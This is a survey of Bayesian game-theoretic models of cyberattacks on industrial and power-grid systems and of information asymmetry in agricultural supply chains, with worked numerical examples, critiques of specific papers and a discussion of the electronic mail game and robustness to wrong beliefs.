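The case study has three stages and ends at the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard computer model of a chemical plant that makes two liquid products from four gases. In the first stage, the defender chooses which staff to train against fraudulent e-mails. In the second, the defender permits or restricts wider access. In the third, the defender monitors communication with the plant's sensors selectively or completely. The attacker has one of four levels of access at this stage, and wants to make the plant less efficient without causing a shutdown,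 which would reveal the intrusion.

The damage in the last stage comes from the plant model. Huang and Zhu measured the plant's hourly value as

$$U = R\,Q\,P - C,$$

where $R$ is the production rate, $Q$ the share of the more valuable product, $P$ its price and $C$ the operating cost. They simulated the plant in normal operation and at each level of access, then averaged $U$ over time. These averages include the hours that the plant needs to recover after the attacker has lost access. The other payoffs, such as the cost of training and the penalty for being caught, are assumptions. For the prior, they suggest past experience or, failing that, equal probabilities.

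If an undetected attack does damage $L$ and a detected attacker loses $r$, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and holding back when the defender monitors completely with probability $L/(L+r)$. A heavier penalty $r$ therefore reduces the monitoring needed. It can also make the highest level of access less attractive to the attacker than a lower one.

The defender benefited in the last stage from hiding its type. Once the attacker thought the defender was more likely than not to be sophisticated, it attacked less often, and a primitive defender did as well as a sophisticated one. Over all three stages, a sophisticated defender earned up to 56 per cent more than a primitive one. Preventing the attacker from gathering useful intelligence beforehand raised the defender's payoff by up to 41 per cent and lowered the attacker's by up to 38 per cent.

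The defender did best when both sides knew each other's type. When the attacker hid its type and had useful intelligence, a sophisticated defender lost $55,570 compared with that case. When the defender also hid its type, the loss fell to $35,570, a reduction of 36 per cent rather than the 64 per cent Huang and Zhu report.

Huang and Zhu also report that updating made the defender more suspicious of an actual attacker, especially when the prior was badly wrong. Bayes' rule guarantees such a rise on average if the attacker plays the strategy that the defender expects. The result is therefore a check on the calculation and provides little evidence about real intruders, because none took part. They say the main difficulty of their approach is identifying payoffs and feasible actions.

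*Game Theoretic Honeypot Deployment in Smart Grid* uses a multi-stage Bayesian game to model a defender who is unsure of the attacker's payoffs. The defender periodically replaces some of the grid's real devices with honeypots, which improves security but leaves fewer real devices connected. The evaluation used simulations.

### Falsified grid measurements

Grid operators use a program called a state estimator to combine many readings into an estimate of the power flowing through the network. An attacker who falsifies these readings can cause damage without touching any equipment, because the operator will schedule the wrong generation. Tian, Dong and Wang (2021), in *Analysis of false data injection attacks in power systems*, model such an attack as a dynamic Bayesian game in which the defender does not know the attacker's type.

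They calculate the payoffs with a bi-level model, in which one optimisation problem contains another. In such models, the outer problem is typically to find the attacker's most damaging error, and the inner problem is to find the operator's cheapest response to the readings it receives. Suppose a town needs 100 MW and imports power at 20 per MWh over a line that can carry exactly 100 MW. A local plant charges 60 per MWh. If a false reading overstates the town's demand by 10 MW, the operator buys 10 MW of unneeded local power and wastes 600 an hour. If the line had spare capacity, the same error would waste only 200 an hour. How much an attacker gains by falsifying a reading therefore depends on the physical network, and the defender can direct its resources to the load measurements most at risk.

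The defender updates its belief about the attacker from past play and from the relationships between measurements. Physical laws link the readings in a grid, so a reading that disagrees with those around it is evidence of tampering. *Analysis of false data injection attacks in power systems* proves that both this belief and the Bayesian Nash equilibrium converge. A belief that has converged may still be wrong. For example, a sensor node that stops monitoring its neighbour also stops revising its belief, even if the neighbour is malicious.

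Yi and Xu (2024) model the same problem as a static Bayesian game but calculate the payoffs differently. They use a tree of possible attacks and countermeasures, which includes economic indicators, to work out what each side can expect to gain.

### A virtual power plant with a learned controller

The operator of a virtual power plant controls its own generators and batteries but often has no map of the local network that connects them. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that works without this map. The operator makes small secret changes to the output of some devices and checks whether the voltage at others responds as expected. A missing or distorted response suggests that somebody is interfering.

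Let $s$ be the size of the expected response relative to the noise, and let $z$ set how strict the test is. Writing $Q(u)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $u$, the test has these chances of being right:

$$P(\text{detects a missing response}) = 1 - Q\big(z + \tfrac{s}{2}\big), \qquad P(\text{recognises normal operation}) = Q\big(z - \tfrac{s}{2}\big).$$

With $z = 1.645$, raising $s$ from 2 to 6 cuts the rate of false alarms in normal operation from 74 to 9 per cent. But larger test signals disturb the power supply more, so the operator has to decide how large to make them. (Algikar and colleagues print the first formula without "1 −", which would make attacks harder to detect as the signal grew. This is presumably a misprint.)

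An attacker's type has five parts: its aggressiveness, its stealth, when the attack starts, how quickly it builds up, and the attack's class (false readings, altered commands or blocked messages). Aggressiveness and stealth determine the attack's strength. For example, an attacker with an aggressiveness of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.5 acts at 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 40 per cent of full strength.

The operator is the leader in a Bayesian Stackelberg game and holds a belief over these types. Algikar and colleagues proved that, under the strong Stackelberg convention, an equilibrium exists for any such belief if both sides choose from closed and bounded sets and their payoffs are bounded and continuous.

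However, the attacker's payoff formula does not include the operator's current test signals. The attacker's best response is therefore the same whatever the operator commits to, which removes the usual advantage of committing first. The attacker adapts only from one episode to the next.

The game's solution is only a recommendation to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. If the recommended signal is $a_D$ and the controller chooses $a$, the controller's reward falls by $\lambda \lVert a - a_D \rVert^2$. Algikar and colleagues proved that $a$ then stays within a distance $L/\lambda$ of $a_D$, where $L$ limits how fast the rest of the reward can change with $a$. The proof assumes that the controller has found the signal with the highest reward, which training does not guarantee. They also limit how much payoff the operator can lose, but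 only against the attacker the operator expects, who may differ from the actual one.

They tested the method on computer models of two standard distribution networks, one with 13 connection points and 7 controllable devices, the other with 123 connection points and 62 devices. The class of attack changed during each run, and the defence had to identify it. The scores below are macro-F1 values averaged over ten runs. Macro-F1 measures classification accuracy across the three classes and equals 1 when every answer is right. TD3 and PPO are common training algorithms.

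| Method | 13 points, changing attacker | 13 points, changing attacker and network | 123 points, changing attacker | 123 points, changing attacker and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 with game | 0.650 | 0.714 | 0.696 | 0.717 |
| TD3 alone | 0.571 | 0.620 | 0.513 | 0.520 |
| PPO with game | 0.572 | 0.591 | 0.649 | 0.587 |
| PPO alone | 0.625 | 0.670 | 0.664 | 0.632 |
| Random test signals | 0.606 | 0.660 | 0.502 | 0.517 |

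Adding the game raised TD3's score and lowered PPO's in every condition, including a third where only the network changed. The paper is therefore wrong to conclude that combining the game with learning consistently beats learning alone. TD3 with the game had the highest average in every condition, but its lead over the best method without the game was between 0.025 and 0.087, always less than the standard deviation of its own scores. On the smaller network, random test signals did nearly as well.

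It is also unclear how the game helped TD3. On the larger network, the game made the expected response 0.14 decibels clearer, or about 3 per cent, which seems too little to explain an average rise of 0.18 in the score. Algikar and colleagues chose weights to reflect the relative importance of different kinds of damage, and drew the attackers from distributions they had designed. They did not test the method on physical equipment or against coordinated attacks on several devices.

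### Takeover contests with an insider

Some attackers have help from inside the organisation. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an insider to FlipIt, the contest for control that Pawlick and colleagues used to decide when to trust a cloud service. The insider takes or leaks a share $\gamma$ of whatever the defender controls. A malicious insider keeps what they steal, a corrupt one earns a fee from the attacker, and a careless one leaks by accident. The defender does not know which of these types it employs.

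Let full control be worth 1, and let $k_D$ and $k_A$ be the costs of each move to the defender and the attacker. If $k_D/k_A$ is below $1-\gamma$, the defender moves at a rate of $1/(2k_A)$ in equilibrium and earns

$$1 - \gamma - \frac{k_D}{k_A}.$$

When the insider is known to be malicious, the defender can gain from having higher costs. Suppose the attacker's cost is $k_A = 1$ and the insider can steal up to 75 per cent, at a cost of 0.6 per unit. If the defender's cost is $k_D = 0.15$, the defender has control 70 per cent of the time. Each unit stolen is then worth 0.7 to the insider, which is more than it costs, so the insider steals as much as possible and the defender earns 0.10. If $k_D = 0.85$, the defender has control only 57.5 per cent of the time. Each unit stolen is then worth less than it costs, so the insider steals nothing and the defender earns 0.15.

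The results for an insider of unknown type are less reliable, because Jiao and colleagues have all three types choose a single $\gamma$ that maximises their average payoff, whereas in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium each type chooses its own action. Careless insiders have a payoff of zero, so they don't affect the choice of $\gamma$, which leads to a theorem that the proportion of careless insiders has no effect on the defender. If each type had its own $\gamma$, the proportion would matter, because careless insiders leak too.

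To test the strategy for an unknown insider, Jiao and colleagues ran a simulated process on three rented cloud machines, with scripted players competing for control. They set the costs by hand and gave each type of insider the same probability. Over 36 runs, the strategy earned a total of 8.70, compared with 5.28 for strategies that were each based on one assumed type of insider, when that assumption was correct in a quarter of the runs. But it also earned more, 8.26 compared with 5.80, when the assumption was correct in every run.

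The defender gains because it faces fewer attacks. With these costs, it moves at a rate of 0.5 under every strategy, but Jiao and colleagues assume that the attacker switches strategies along with the defender. The attacker moves at a rate of 0.1 in the runs for an unknown insider and up to 0.4 in the others. The strategy for an unknown insider is also based on the assumption that the insider steals nothing, although both a malicious and a corrupt insider would profit from stealing at these costs.

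In *Deception Equilibrium Analysis for Three-Party Stackelberg Game with Insider* (2026), the defender of a power grid has private information about how heavily it will penalise leaks, and it tries to make the insider overestimate the penalty. If the insider leaks with probability $y$ and the attackers falsify readings by a total of $Z$, the expected damage is $\lambda(1+\alpha y)Z$. With $\alpha = 2$, the expected damage is three times as high when the insider is certain to leak as when the insider never leaks. Persuading the insider to leak only half the time, rather than always, would cut the damage by a third, even if the attackers did not change their behaviour.

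### How much to spend on protection

An operator has to set a security budget before any of these contests begins. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Games for Optimal Cybersecurity Investment with Incomplete Information on the Attacker*, model this decision for a single piece of equipment, such as a workstation in a nuclear plant's control system. The defender invests $a$, and an attacker of type $\theta$ spends $e_\theta$ on the attack, without either seeing the other's choice. The attack succeeds with probability

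$$\frac{e_\theta}{\alpha_\theta\,(a + e_\theta + \beta)},$$

where $\beta$ is the protection already in place and a larger $\alpha_\theta$ means a less capable attacker. A success costs the defender $C$, and the attacker gains the same amount. If the defender invests at all and every type attacks, solving the equilibrium conditions gives

$$a = \frac{C}{4}\left(\sum_\theta \frac{p_\theta}{\sqrt{\alpha_\theta}}\right)^2 - \beta,$$

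where $p_\theta$ is the probability of type $\theta$.

In their example, $C$ is $1,000 and $\beta$ is $5. The attacker is strong ($\alpha = 5$) with probability 0.6 and otherwise weak ($\alpha = 10$). The defender invests $33.97, a strong attacker spends $49.31 and a weak one spends $23.46. The defender's expected loss, including the investment, is $116.03. It would be about $132 if the defender invested nothing and the attackers adjusted their spending in response.

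The defender's investment depends heavily on its prior about the attacker's strength. It would invest $20 if it were certain that the attacker was weak and $45 if certain that the attacker was strong. A weak attacker spends less when the defender thinks a strong one is more likely, because the defender is then better protected.

If a successful attack would cost less than about $128, the formula gives a recommended new investment of zero, even though attackers still attack (Zhao and colleagues put this threshold at about $120). Each dollar of existing protection reduces the recommended new investment by one dollar.

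Announcing the investment in advance would not change the best amount to invest in this model. A slight increase from the equilibrium investment makes a strong attacker spend more and a weak one spend less, and the two effects cancel on average.

Zhao and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the method, and they acknowledge that the parameters and functions are typically unknown in practice. The estimate of $C$, the damage from an attack, is especially important because the recommended total of new and existing protection is proportional to it.

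## Agricultural supply chains: private knowledge of demand, quality and yield

Farmers and the companies that buy from them want to trade with each other, but they have private information. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2024), farmers rarely know what distant consumers want, and buyers order a crop without knowing its quality. Nobody knows the yield at planting time, and only the farmer knows how much work went into the crop.

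Devices can change what each party knows. A text message can tell a farmer the wholesale price that only the trader used to know. An analyser at a milk collection centre can measure the fat in a delivery, and a digital record can link the result to the supplier. Van Campenhout, Kariuki and colleagues explain in *When milk quality pays* that without such tools, farmers have little incentive to improve their milk, because traders pool it and it passes through several hands before reaching a processor.

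Most models in this field describe trade between farmers and firms, not automatic control. People decide what to plant, order or charge, using information from the devices.

### What a forecast is worth

Suppose two farmers grow the same crop at no cost. The price will be $A - q_1 - q_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their outputs and $A$ is equally likely to be 80 or 120. Before planting, each farmer privately receives a forecast of $A$ that is right 80 per cent of the time. Given $A$, the two forecasts are independent.

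A farmer with a good forecast expects $A$ to be 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 80 = 112. The other farmer also has a good forecast with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a bad forecast, the corresponding figures are 88 and 0.32. As with the two generators, the best output is half the difference between the expected value of $A$ and the other's expected output, so the outputs after good and bad forecasts satisfy

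$$q_G = \frac{112 - 0.68\,q_G - 0.32\,q_B}{2}, \qquad q_B = \frac{88 - 0.32\,q_G - 0.68\,q_B}{2}.$$

Adding the equations gives $q_G + q_B = 66.67$, and subtracting them gives $q_G - q_B = 10.17$. Each farmer therefore grows 38.4 after a good forecast and 28.2 after a bad one. Without forecasts, each would grow 33.3.

Each farmer's expected profit equals the square of its output. This profit averages 1,137.0 with the private forecasts and 1,111.1 without them, so the private forecast is worth 25.9. If both farmers saw the same forecast, each would grow 37.3 or 29.3, depending on the forecast, which is a third of the expected value of $A$. Each would then gain only 16 over having no forecast.

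The forecast is worth less when shared because the other farmer also reacts to it. Good news raises the expected value of $A$ by 12. If the forecast is private, the other farmer may have received bad news, so the other farmer's expected output rises by only 1.8. The farmer with the good news raises its own output by half the difference, $(12 - 1.8)/2 = 5.1$. If the forecast is shared, the other farmer is certain to grow 4 more, so the increase is only $(12 - 4)/2 = 4$. The gain in profit is the square of this change in output.

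The same method gives the value of other arrangements. Every forecast is right 80 per cent of the time.

| What the farmers see | Gain to farmer 1 | Gain to farmer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only farmer 1 sees a forecast | 36.0 | 0 |
| Each sees a private forecast | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| Both see the same forecast | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Both see both private forecasts | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Each sees a private forecast and a public one | 29.2 | 29.2 |

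Chen and Tang (2015), in *The Economic Value of Market Information for Farmers in Developing Economies*, studied this kind of competition with both private and public signals. They found that private signals benefit farmers, but less when a public signal is available or becomes more precise. In the table, a private forecast adds 25.9 to a farmer's profit without a public forecast and 13.2 with one.

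Chen and Tang also found that a public signal does not always help farmers who already have private ones. It still adds 3.4 with two farmers. With ten farmers and $A$ either 480 or 520, which keeps prices positive, private forecasts raise each farmer's profit by 5.2. Adding an equally accurate public forecast reduces this gain to 4.7, because all ten farmers respond to the same forecast.

Publishing forecasts can have benefits beyond farmers' profits. In Chen and Tang's model, private and public signals both make prices steadier, and a public signal also reduces inequality between farmers whose private signals differ in accuracy. In the two-farmer game, the standard deviation of the price falls from 20 to 15.0 with private forecasts and to 16.5 with a shared one.

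### Whom to inform

A government can raise total profit more by giving a forecast to one farmer than by giving it to all of them. In the table, telling one farmer raises total profit by 36, while telling both raises it by 32. With ten farmers, telling one still raises it by 36, but telling all ten raises it by only about 12.

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Provision and Farmer Welfare in Developing Economies*, found the same pattern among four or more farmers who differ from one another. Informing a single farmer maximised total income, and informing everyone could be harmful. It was best to inform more farmers when yields were less certain. When farmers competed by setting prices instead of quantities, informing everyone was best, because a farmer who learns that demand is strong will raise their price, which helps their competitors.

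Choosing one farmer to receive public information would be hard to defend politically. Liao (2015), in *Game Theory Applications in Socially Responsible Operations and Operations-Marketing Interface*, proposes a way to avoid this for smallholders who cannot individually affect the price and must choose between two markets. Total income is highest if the government informs only the farmers far from both markets, because those near one market would lose more in transport costs by switching. If the government offers the forecast to everyone for a small fee, only the farmers it wants to inform will buy it.

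Farmers in Liao's work also hear news through neighbours, so each may know a different part of it. A farmer may then respond to good news by growing less. Suppose farmer 1 knows that $A$ is 120 and also sees the forecast that farmer 2 relies on. Farmer 1 learns nothing new about demand from a good forecast, but learns that farmer 2 will grow more. Farmer 1 therefore grows 41.3 after a good forecast and 45.3 after a bad one.

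Competing farmers may not want to share what they know. If farmer 1 tells farmer 2 its forecast, farmer 1's gain falls from 25.9 to 16 when farmer 2 keeps its own forecast private, and from 32.9 to 23.5 when farmer 2 shares it. In *Duopoly information equilibrium* (1984), Vives proved that two firms selling similar goods do better by keeping their information private when they compete on quantity, and that the result reverses when they compete on price.

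Whether firms share information also depends on what the information is about. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, found that firms competing on quantity share nothing about a common unknown, such as demand, but reveal everything about unknowns specific to each firm. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, also found that the incentives reverse when the private information is about costs instead of demand. This is because a rival cuts output when it learns that a firm's costs are low, but expands output when it learns that demand is strong. In the earlier example of two generators, firm 2 would earn 756 on average if it committed in advance to revealing its cost, compared with 736 if it kept the cost secret.

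### Certifying quality

A farming cooperative can use a certificate to signal the quality of its crop. Suppose the crop is equally likely to be fine, worth 10 a crate, or ordinary, worth 4. Only the cooperative knows which, and competing buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. A certificate costs 4 a crate, and an ordinary crop cannot pass the inspection.

In one equilibrium, nobody certifies and buyers pay the average value of 7. A cooperative with a fine crop would get only 10 − 4 = 6 by certifying, so it does not. In another equilibrium, buyers take the lack of a certificate as a sign of an ordinary crop and pay 4 for it. A cooperative with a fine crop then certifies and keeps 6. Both types of cooperative earn less in this equilibrium than the 7 they would get if certificates did not exist.

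*Quality Certification in Agricultural Supply Chains* (Bian, Yan and colleagues, 2022) adds a government that gives the cooperative a free but imperfect demand forecast. The cooperative decides at planting time whether to certify, and a distributor uses that decision when placing its order. Because the distributor learns the true quality only after the harvest, certification can help it order the right amount, a benefit missing from the simpler example. But certification does not always raise the cooperative's profit. That profit can rise or fall as the certificate becomes more expensive, the standard stricter or the forecast more precise.

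The free forecast can also make the cooperative worse off, and a more precise forecast can make its profit drop suddenly. The crate example shows one way this could happen. Suppose strong and weak seasons are equally likely, both crops are worth 1.5 times as much in a strong season and half as much in a weak one, and both sides see the forecast. If the forecast is right with probability $r$, a forecast of a strong season multiplies the expected values by $0.5 + r$. Certifying then raises the price of a fine crop by $3(0.5 + r)$, which exceeds the cost of 4 once $r$ passes 83 per cent.

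Below that level, the cooperative can go without certificates and earn 7 a crate on average. Above it, the cooperative will certify a fine crop after every good forecast. Half the forecasts are good and half the crops are fine, so it pays for a certificate a quarter of the time. Certificates change which crop earns more but don't raise the average price, so paying for them cuts the cooperative's average income from 7 to 6.

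HKUST gives the example of a cooperative in Sichuan that sells loquats, a small orange fruit, through the online retailer Jingdong. The university concludes that governments should consider carefully whether to provide free forecasts. The case for certification is stronger where it changes what farmers produce. Abate, Bernard and colleagues (2021) suggest that third-party certification could help African smallholders compete in domestic markets for staple crops.

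### A buyer that knows the demand

The buyer may also have information that would help the farmers. A distributor that tells a cooperative how much consumers value quality may encourage it to invest in a better crop, which the distributor can then sell. But the cooperative can use the same information to charge more.

Suppose the cooperative sets a wholesale price and the distributor then sells $q$ units at $A - q$ each, with $A$ again 80 or 120. If only the distributor knows $A$, the cooperative charges 50 and the distributor earns 725 on average. If the distributor reveals $A$, the cooperative charges 40 when $A$ is 80 and 60 when it is 120, and the distributor's average profit falls to 650. The distributor should reveal $A$ only if doing so improves the crop enough to make up this loss of 75.

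Fu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Downstream Information Sharing in Agricultural Supply Chains with Investment Spillovers* that a distributor commits to sharing its information only when the cost of improving quality is moderate. When the cost is low, a cooperative may already have made most of the worthwhile improvements to its crop, because each further investment adds less to quality. Researchers had expected the distributor to share whenever the cost was low enough. If the cost is slightly outside the moderate range, a payment agreed in advance can still persuade the distributor to share.

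Farmers of perennial crops often have to invest before anyone can predict what consumers will want at harvest. Fu and colleagues found that a distributor may later disclose part of what it learns about demand, and that expecting this partial disclosure encourages a farmers' cooperative to invest more at the outset than if it expected none.

Keeping the seller uninformed can also hurt the buyer. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *Endogenizing the cost parameter in Cournot oligopoly*, showed that a supplier unsure of demand may charge so much that retailers buy nothing. In the example, if $A$ were 20 instead of 80 when demand is weak, the cooperative would do best to charge 60. The distributor would then order nothing in a weak season, although both sides could have gained from trading at a lower price.

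### Hidden effort and uncertain yield

Soil quality is part of a farmer's type because it is fixed before the farmer signs a contract. Effort is a hidden action that the farmer chooses afterwards in response to the contract's terms. A company therefore needs a prior over soil quality but can work out the effort from the incentives it offers. It may still be unable to enforce a promised level of effort, since bad weather could also cause a poor harvest.

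For example, suppose the harvest equals the farmer's effort $a$ plus a random amount for the weather, the effort costs the farmer $a^2/2$, and the company resells each unit for 10. A company that could observe effort would pay a fixed sum in return for 10 units of effort. If it cannot, it pays a price $p$ per unit, and the farmer chooses $a = p$. A higher price encourages more work but also exposes the farmer to more risk from the weather. If bearing that risk is equivalent to a cost of $p^2/8$, the company should choose $p$ to maximise

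$$10p - \frac{p^2}{2} - \frac{p^2}{8},$$

which gives a price and an effort of 8. The total benefit is 40, compared with 50 when the company can observe effort, so it should spend no more than 10 on supervision.

*Optimal Contract Design in Contract Farming under Asymmetric Effort Information* (2022) studies a company that also lends the farmer money. The paper calls effort "private information", although it is a hidden action. It concludes that farmers work harder when observed, but its formulas imply the opposite. The solution it gives for observed effort is a saddle point of the company's profit, not a maximum, so the comparison between observed and unobserved effort is unreliable.

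The paper also reports that income insurance increases hidden effort. Insurance against bad weather can have this effect, because a farmer who bears less risk can accept a contract that depends more on output. In the example, halving the cost of risk would raise the best price, and so the effort, from 8 to 8.9. But insurance that pays out whenever income is low also protects a farmer who has not worked, which weakens the incentive to work.

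Uncertainty about yield can cause problems even when nobody has private information. *Pricing Strategies for Processing Intermediaries in Agri-chains with Side Markets* (Kouvelis, Li and Xiao, 2025) studies a processing plant that guarantees farmers a minimum price before planting and may raise it after the harvest. The farmers can sell elsewhere, so the plant has to pay more when the crop is small. Farmers who expect this may plant less to push the price up. The plant can therefore earn more by committing to a price before planting than by staying free to raise it later, much as a Stackelberg leader benefits from commitment.

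### Field trials of price information

The models with private forecasts predict that better market information can raise farmers' income. *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers* (Fafchamps and Minten, 2012) reports a randomised trial of such information in 100 villages in Maharashtra. The trial offered some farmers a free one-year subscription to Reuters Market Light, a commercial service that sent 75 to 100 text messages a month about prices, weather and crops. The offer went to all ten sampled farmers in some villages, to only three in others, and to none in the rest.

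The service had no statistically significant effect on the average price that farmers received. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, reports in its summary, *Improving Price Negotiations and Profits through SMS-based Agricultural Information for Farmers*, that the service also did not reduce crop losses or change how people farmed. Farmers who used it were somewhat more likely to sell at distant markets and to sort their crops by quality. Younger subscribers received prices about 6 per cent higher. The World Bank decided, based on the trial, not to launch a large project to supply price information by phone across India.

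The result was weak partly because only 59 per cent of the farmers offered the service activated it. Most also sold almost everything at one nearby wholesale market, so they could make little use of news about other markets. The effect may also be small in theory. In the two-farmer game, a private forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time raises profit by only 2.3 per cent, which would be hard to detect in a survey of 933 farmers with varied crops and harvests.

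A trial with potato farmers in West Bengal is a closer test of a Bayesian game. In *Asymmetric Information and Middleman Margins*, Mitra, Mookherjee and colleagues (2018) studied farmers who sold to village middlemen and did not know the wholesale price. When city retail prices rose by 1 rupee, wholesale prices rose by 0.81 rupees, but the price paid to farmers rose by only 0.02 rupees, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

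In their model, a farmer who rejects the village middleman's offer can take the potatoes to a trader at a local market, who will pay more when the wholesale price is high. The village middleman knows the wholesale price, so if the offer varied with it, the farmer could infer what to expect at the market. The middleman does best in a pooling equilibrium, making the same offer whatever the wholesale price.

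Suppose the market trader will pay the farmer 2 or 3 rupees per kilo, with equal probability. A farmer who does not know the trader's price will accept 2.5 from the village middleman, or slightly less to avoid the risk. A farmer who knows it will accept 2 when the market is weak and insist on 3 when it is strong. Information therefore makes the farmer's price follow the wholesale price more closely but barely changes the average.

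In the trial, four farmers in each of 24 villages received daily phone calls about wholesale prices. In another 24 villages, a local vendor posted the prices in public, and the last 24 villages received no information. Average sales and prices did not change, but the prices paid to farmers followed wholesale prices more closely in the informed villages. Mitra and colleagues found the results inconsistent with several other explanations, including contracts in which middlemen insure farmers against price changes. The evidence supports the model's predictions about prices, though it does not directly show what farmers infer from an offer.

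Mitra and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the middlemen's market power, since the farmers cannot sell directly to wholesale buyers. They contrast this with research from other parts of India, where farmers do sell directly. There, better price information reduced price differences between markets or raised average prices.

### Field trials of advice and quality testing

The economics of advice about growing a crop are different, because a farmer can benefit from it without learning anything about competitors. Casaburi, Kremer and Mullainathan (2019), in *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production*, tested text messages to Kenyan farmers who grew sugar cane for a company. The messages raised yields by 11.5 per cent, mostly among farmers who had no agricultural training and little contact with company staff. An earlier account, *Harnessing ICT to increase ag production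 in Kenya* (Casaburi, 2013), estimated that, per farmer, the messages earned the farmer about $54 and the company about $43, and cost $0.30. But a follow-up trial of the same messages found no significant effect, so the first result may not reliably indicate what such programmes achieve.

The Ugandan dairy trial tested a physical sensor, the milk analyser. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Incentivizing quality in dairy value chains*, no market for quality had developed even though processors wanted better milk and farmers could produce it. The researchers randomly assigned milk analysers and digital record-keeping to some collection centres, and education campaigns to some farmers. Preliminary results in Ariong, Chamberlin and colleagues (2024), *Accelerating quality upgrading in Ugandan dairy value chains*, showed significantly better milk at centres with analysers.

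This is consistent with measurement giving suppliers a reason to improve quality. However, an analyser can also help a centre reject poor or diluted milk, so better milk at the centre does not by itself prove that farmers changed how they produce it. Van Campenhout and colleagues note that the results cover only the short run, and they expect larger effects if quality premiums lead farmers to invest in breeds such as Jersey cows, whose milk is richer in fat.

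## When the prior is wrong or the opponent does not optimise

The strategies described so far are best for a particular prior, against players who respond optimally. In the earlier commitment game with two follower types, the leader's best probability of playing a is either 1/2 or 2/3, depending on how likely type 1 is. A leader who gives type 1 a probability of 0.95 chooses 2/3 and expects a payoff of 3.57. If the true probability is 0.6, its expected payoff is 2.87. Committing to 1/2 would have given it 3.5 in either case.

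The bolder commitment therefore gains 0.07 if the leader's prior is right and loses 0.63 if the true figure is 0.6. A 10 per cent chance of that error is enough to make the cautious commitment better. A leader who can assign probabilities to its possible errors only needs to average over them to get a new prior. It needs other methods if it has no basis for those probabilities, or if the error concerns what players believe about one another.

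### The electronic mail game

Players who are all right about the facts can still fail to coordinate because they are unsure what the others know. Ariel Rubinstein (1989) showed this in *The Electronic Mail Game* with the game described earlier, in which the players' computers confirm each other's messages about good conditions until one is lost. A player who acts alone loses 0.6, and acting is worthwhile only if the other player also acts with probability at least 0.6.

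When half the messages went missing, neither player ever acted. Now suppose that only 1 per cent go missing and that good and bad conditions are equally likely.

1. Player 2 has received nothing. Either conditions are bad, which had a probability of 0.5, or they are good and the message went missing, which had a probability of 0.005. Bad conditions are now 99 per cent likely, so player 2 stays put.
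2. Player 1 has sent a message and heard nothing back. Either the message went missing, with probability 0.01, or the reply did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. There is thus a 50.25 per cent chance that player 2 received nothing and is staying put. Player 2 acts with a probability of at most 0.4975, which is below 0.6, so player 1 stays put.
3. Player 2 has confirmed the first message and heard nothing more. By the same calculation, there is a 50.25 per cent chance that the confirmation went missing and player 1 is staying put, so player 2 does too.

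The same argument applies after every further message. In good conditions, the computers send an average of 100 messages before one is lost, but the players still do nothing.

The failure depends on the players having separate interests. If both lose 0.6 whenever either acts alone, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 acts whenever conditions are good and player 2 acts whenever it has received a message. Player 1 no longer prefers to stay put after an unanswered message, because it would lose 0.6 if player 2 had received the message and acted. An engineer who programs both devices can therefore restore coordination by giving them a shared payoff, but two companies that each own one device may not agree to that.

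### How far small doubts can reach

The result reverses if the alternative to good conditions is excellent conditions, in which a player benefits from acting even alone. Player 1's computer sends a message only if conditions are good rather than excellent, and half the messages are lost. If player 2 receives nothing, it assigns excellent conditions a probability of 2/3, so it acts. If player 1's first message goes unanswered, player 1 therefore expects player 2 to act with a probability of at least 2/3. This exceeds 0.6, so player 1 acts, and the argument again repeats for every later message.

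A player whose computer has sent or received ten messages has the same first ten levels of belief in both versions, but always acts in one and never acts in the other. An analyst who could observe only those ten levels could not predict whether the player would act.

Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this problem is general in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007). Their result concerns rationalizable actions, which are those left after repeatedly removing every action that is not a best response to any belief about the remaining actions. Suppose a type in a finite model has several rationalizable actions. For any one of them, and for any number of levels $k$, there is another type whose first $k$ levels of belief are almost the same and whose only rationalizable action is that one.

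The proof builds these types one level at a time. It assumes that for every action, some conceivable state of the world makes that action best whatever the other players do, so a type that is certain of that state will take the action. When an action is the unique best response to some belief about the state and the opponents' actions, Weinstein and Yildiz replace each opponent's action in that belief with an opponent type that will take only that action. The new type has the same beliefs about the state, but it has only one possible view of what its opponents will do, so only one action is rational for it. They then use the new types as opponents at the next level.

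Economists often choose among several equilibria with an extra criterion, such as picking the one that gives everyone the highest payoff. The theorem implies that a forecast made this way is robust to small errors about the players' beliefs only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy, in which case the criterion was unnecessary. The forecast for the two generators is robust because repeated elimination leaves only their equilibrium outputs, but a forecast for the two grid operators who share a line is not, because each could reasonably repair the line or leave it to the other.

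### Whether players hold such beliefs

Weinstein and Yildiz treat two situations as close if the players' present beliefs are similar. But in both versions of the electronic mail game, the prior assigns probability 1/2 to conditions that the players later rule out. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris had required close situations to have similar priors, and under that requirement no situation close to the original game makes everyone act. Their requirement suits sensors programmed with a shared prior better than it suits a utility facing an intruder.

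Penta (2013) objects that the assumption about conceivable states often makes the test stricter than necessary. For instance, if physical limits mean that a joint action can never succeed with only one participant, a modeller can rule out the case in which conditions are good enough for one participant to succeed alone.

Another reply is that people do not reason through unlimited levels. In *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, Strzalecki (2014) limits how many steps each player can reason and assumes that each believes its opponents can reason through fewer. A sophisticated player who mostly expects unsophisticated opponents will then act largely as they do. Strzalecki proved that, under fairly general assumptions about these beliefs, there is some number of messages after which all such players can coordinate.

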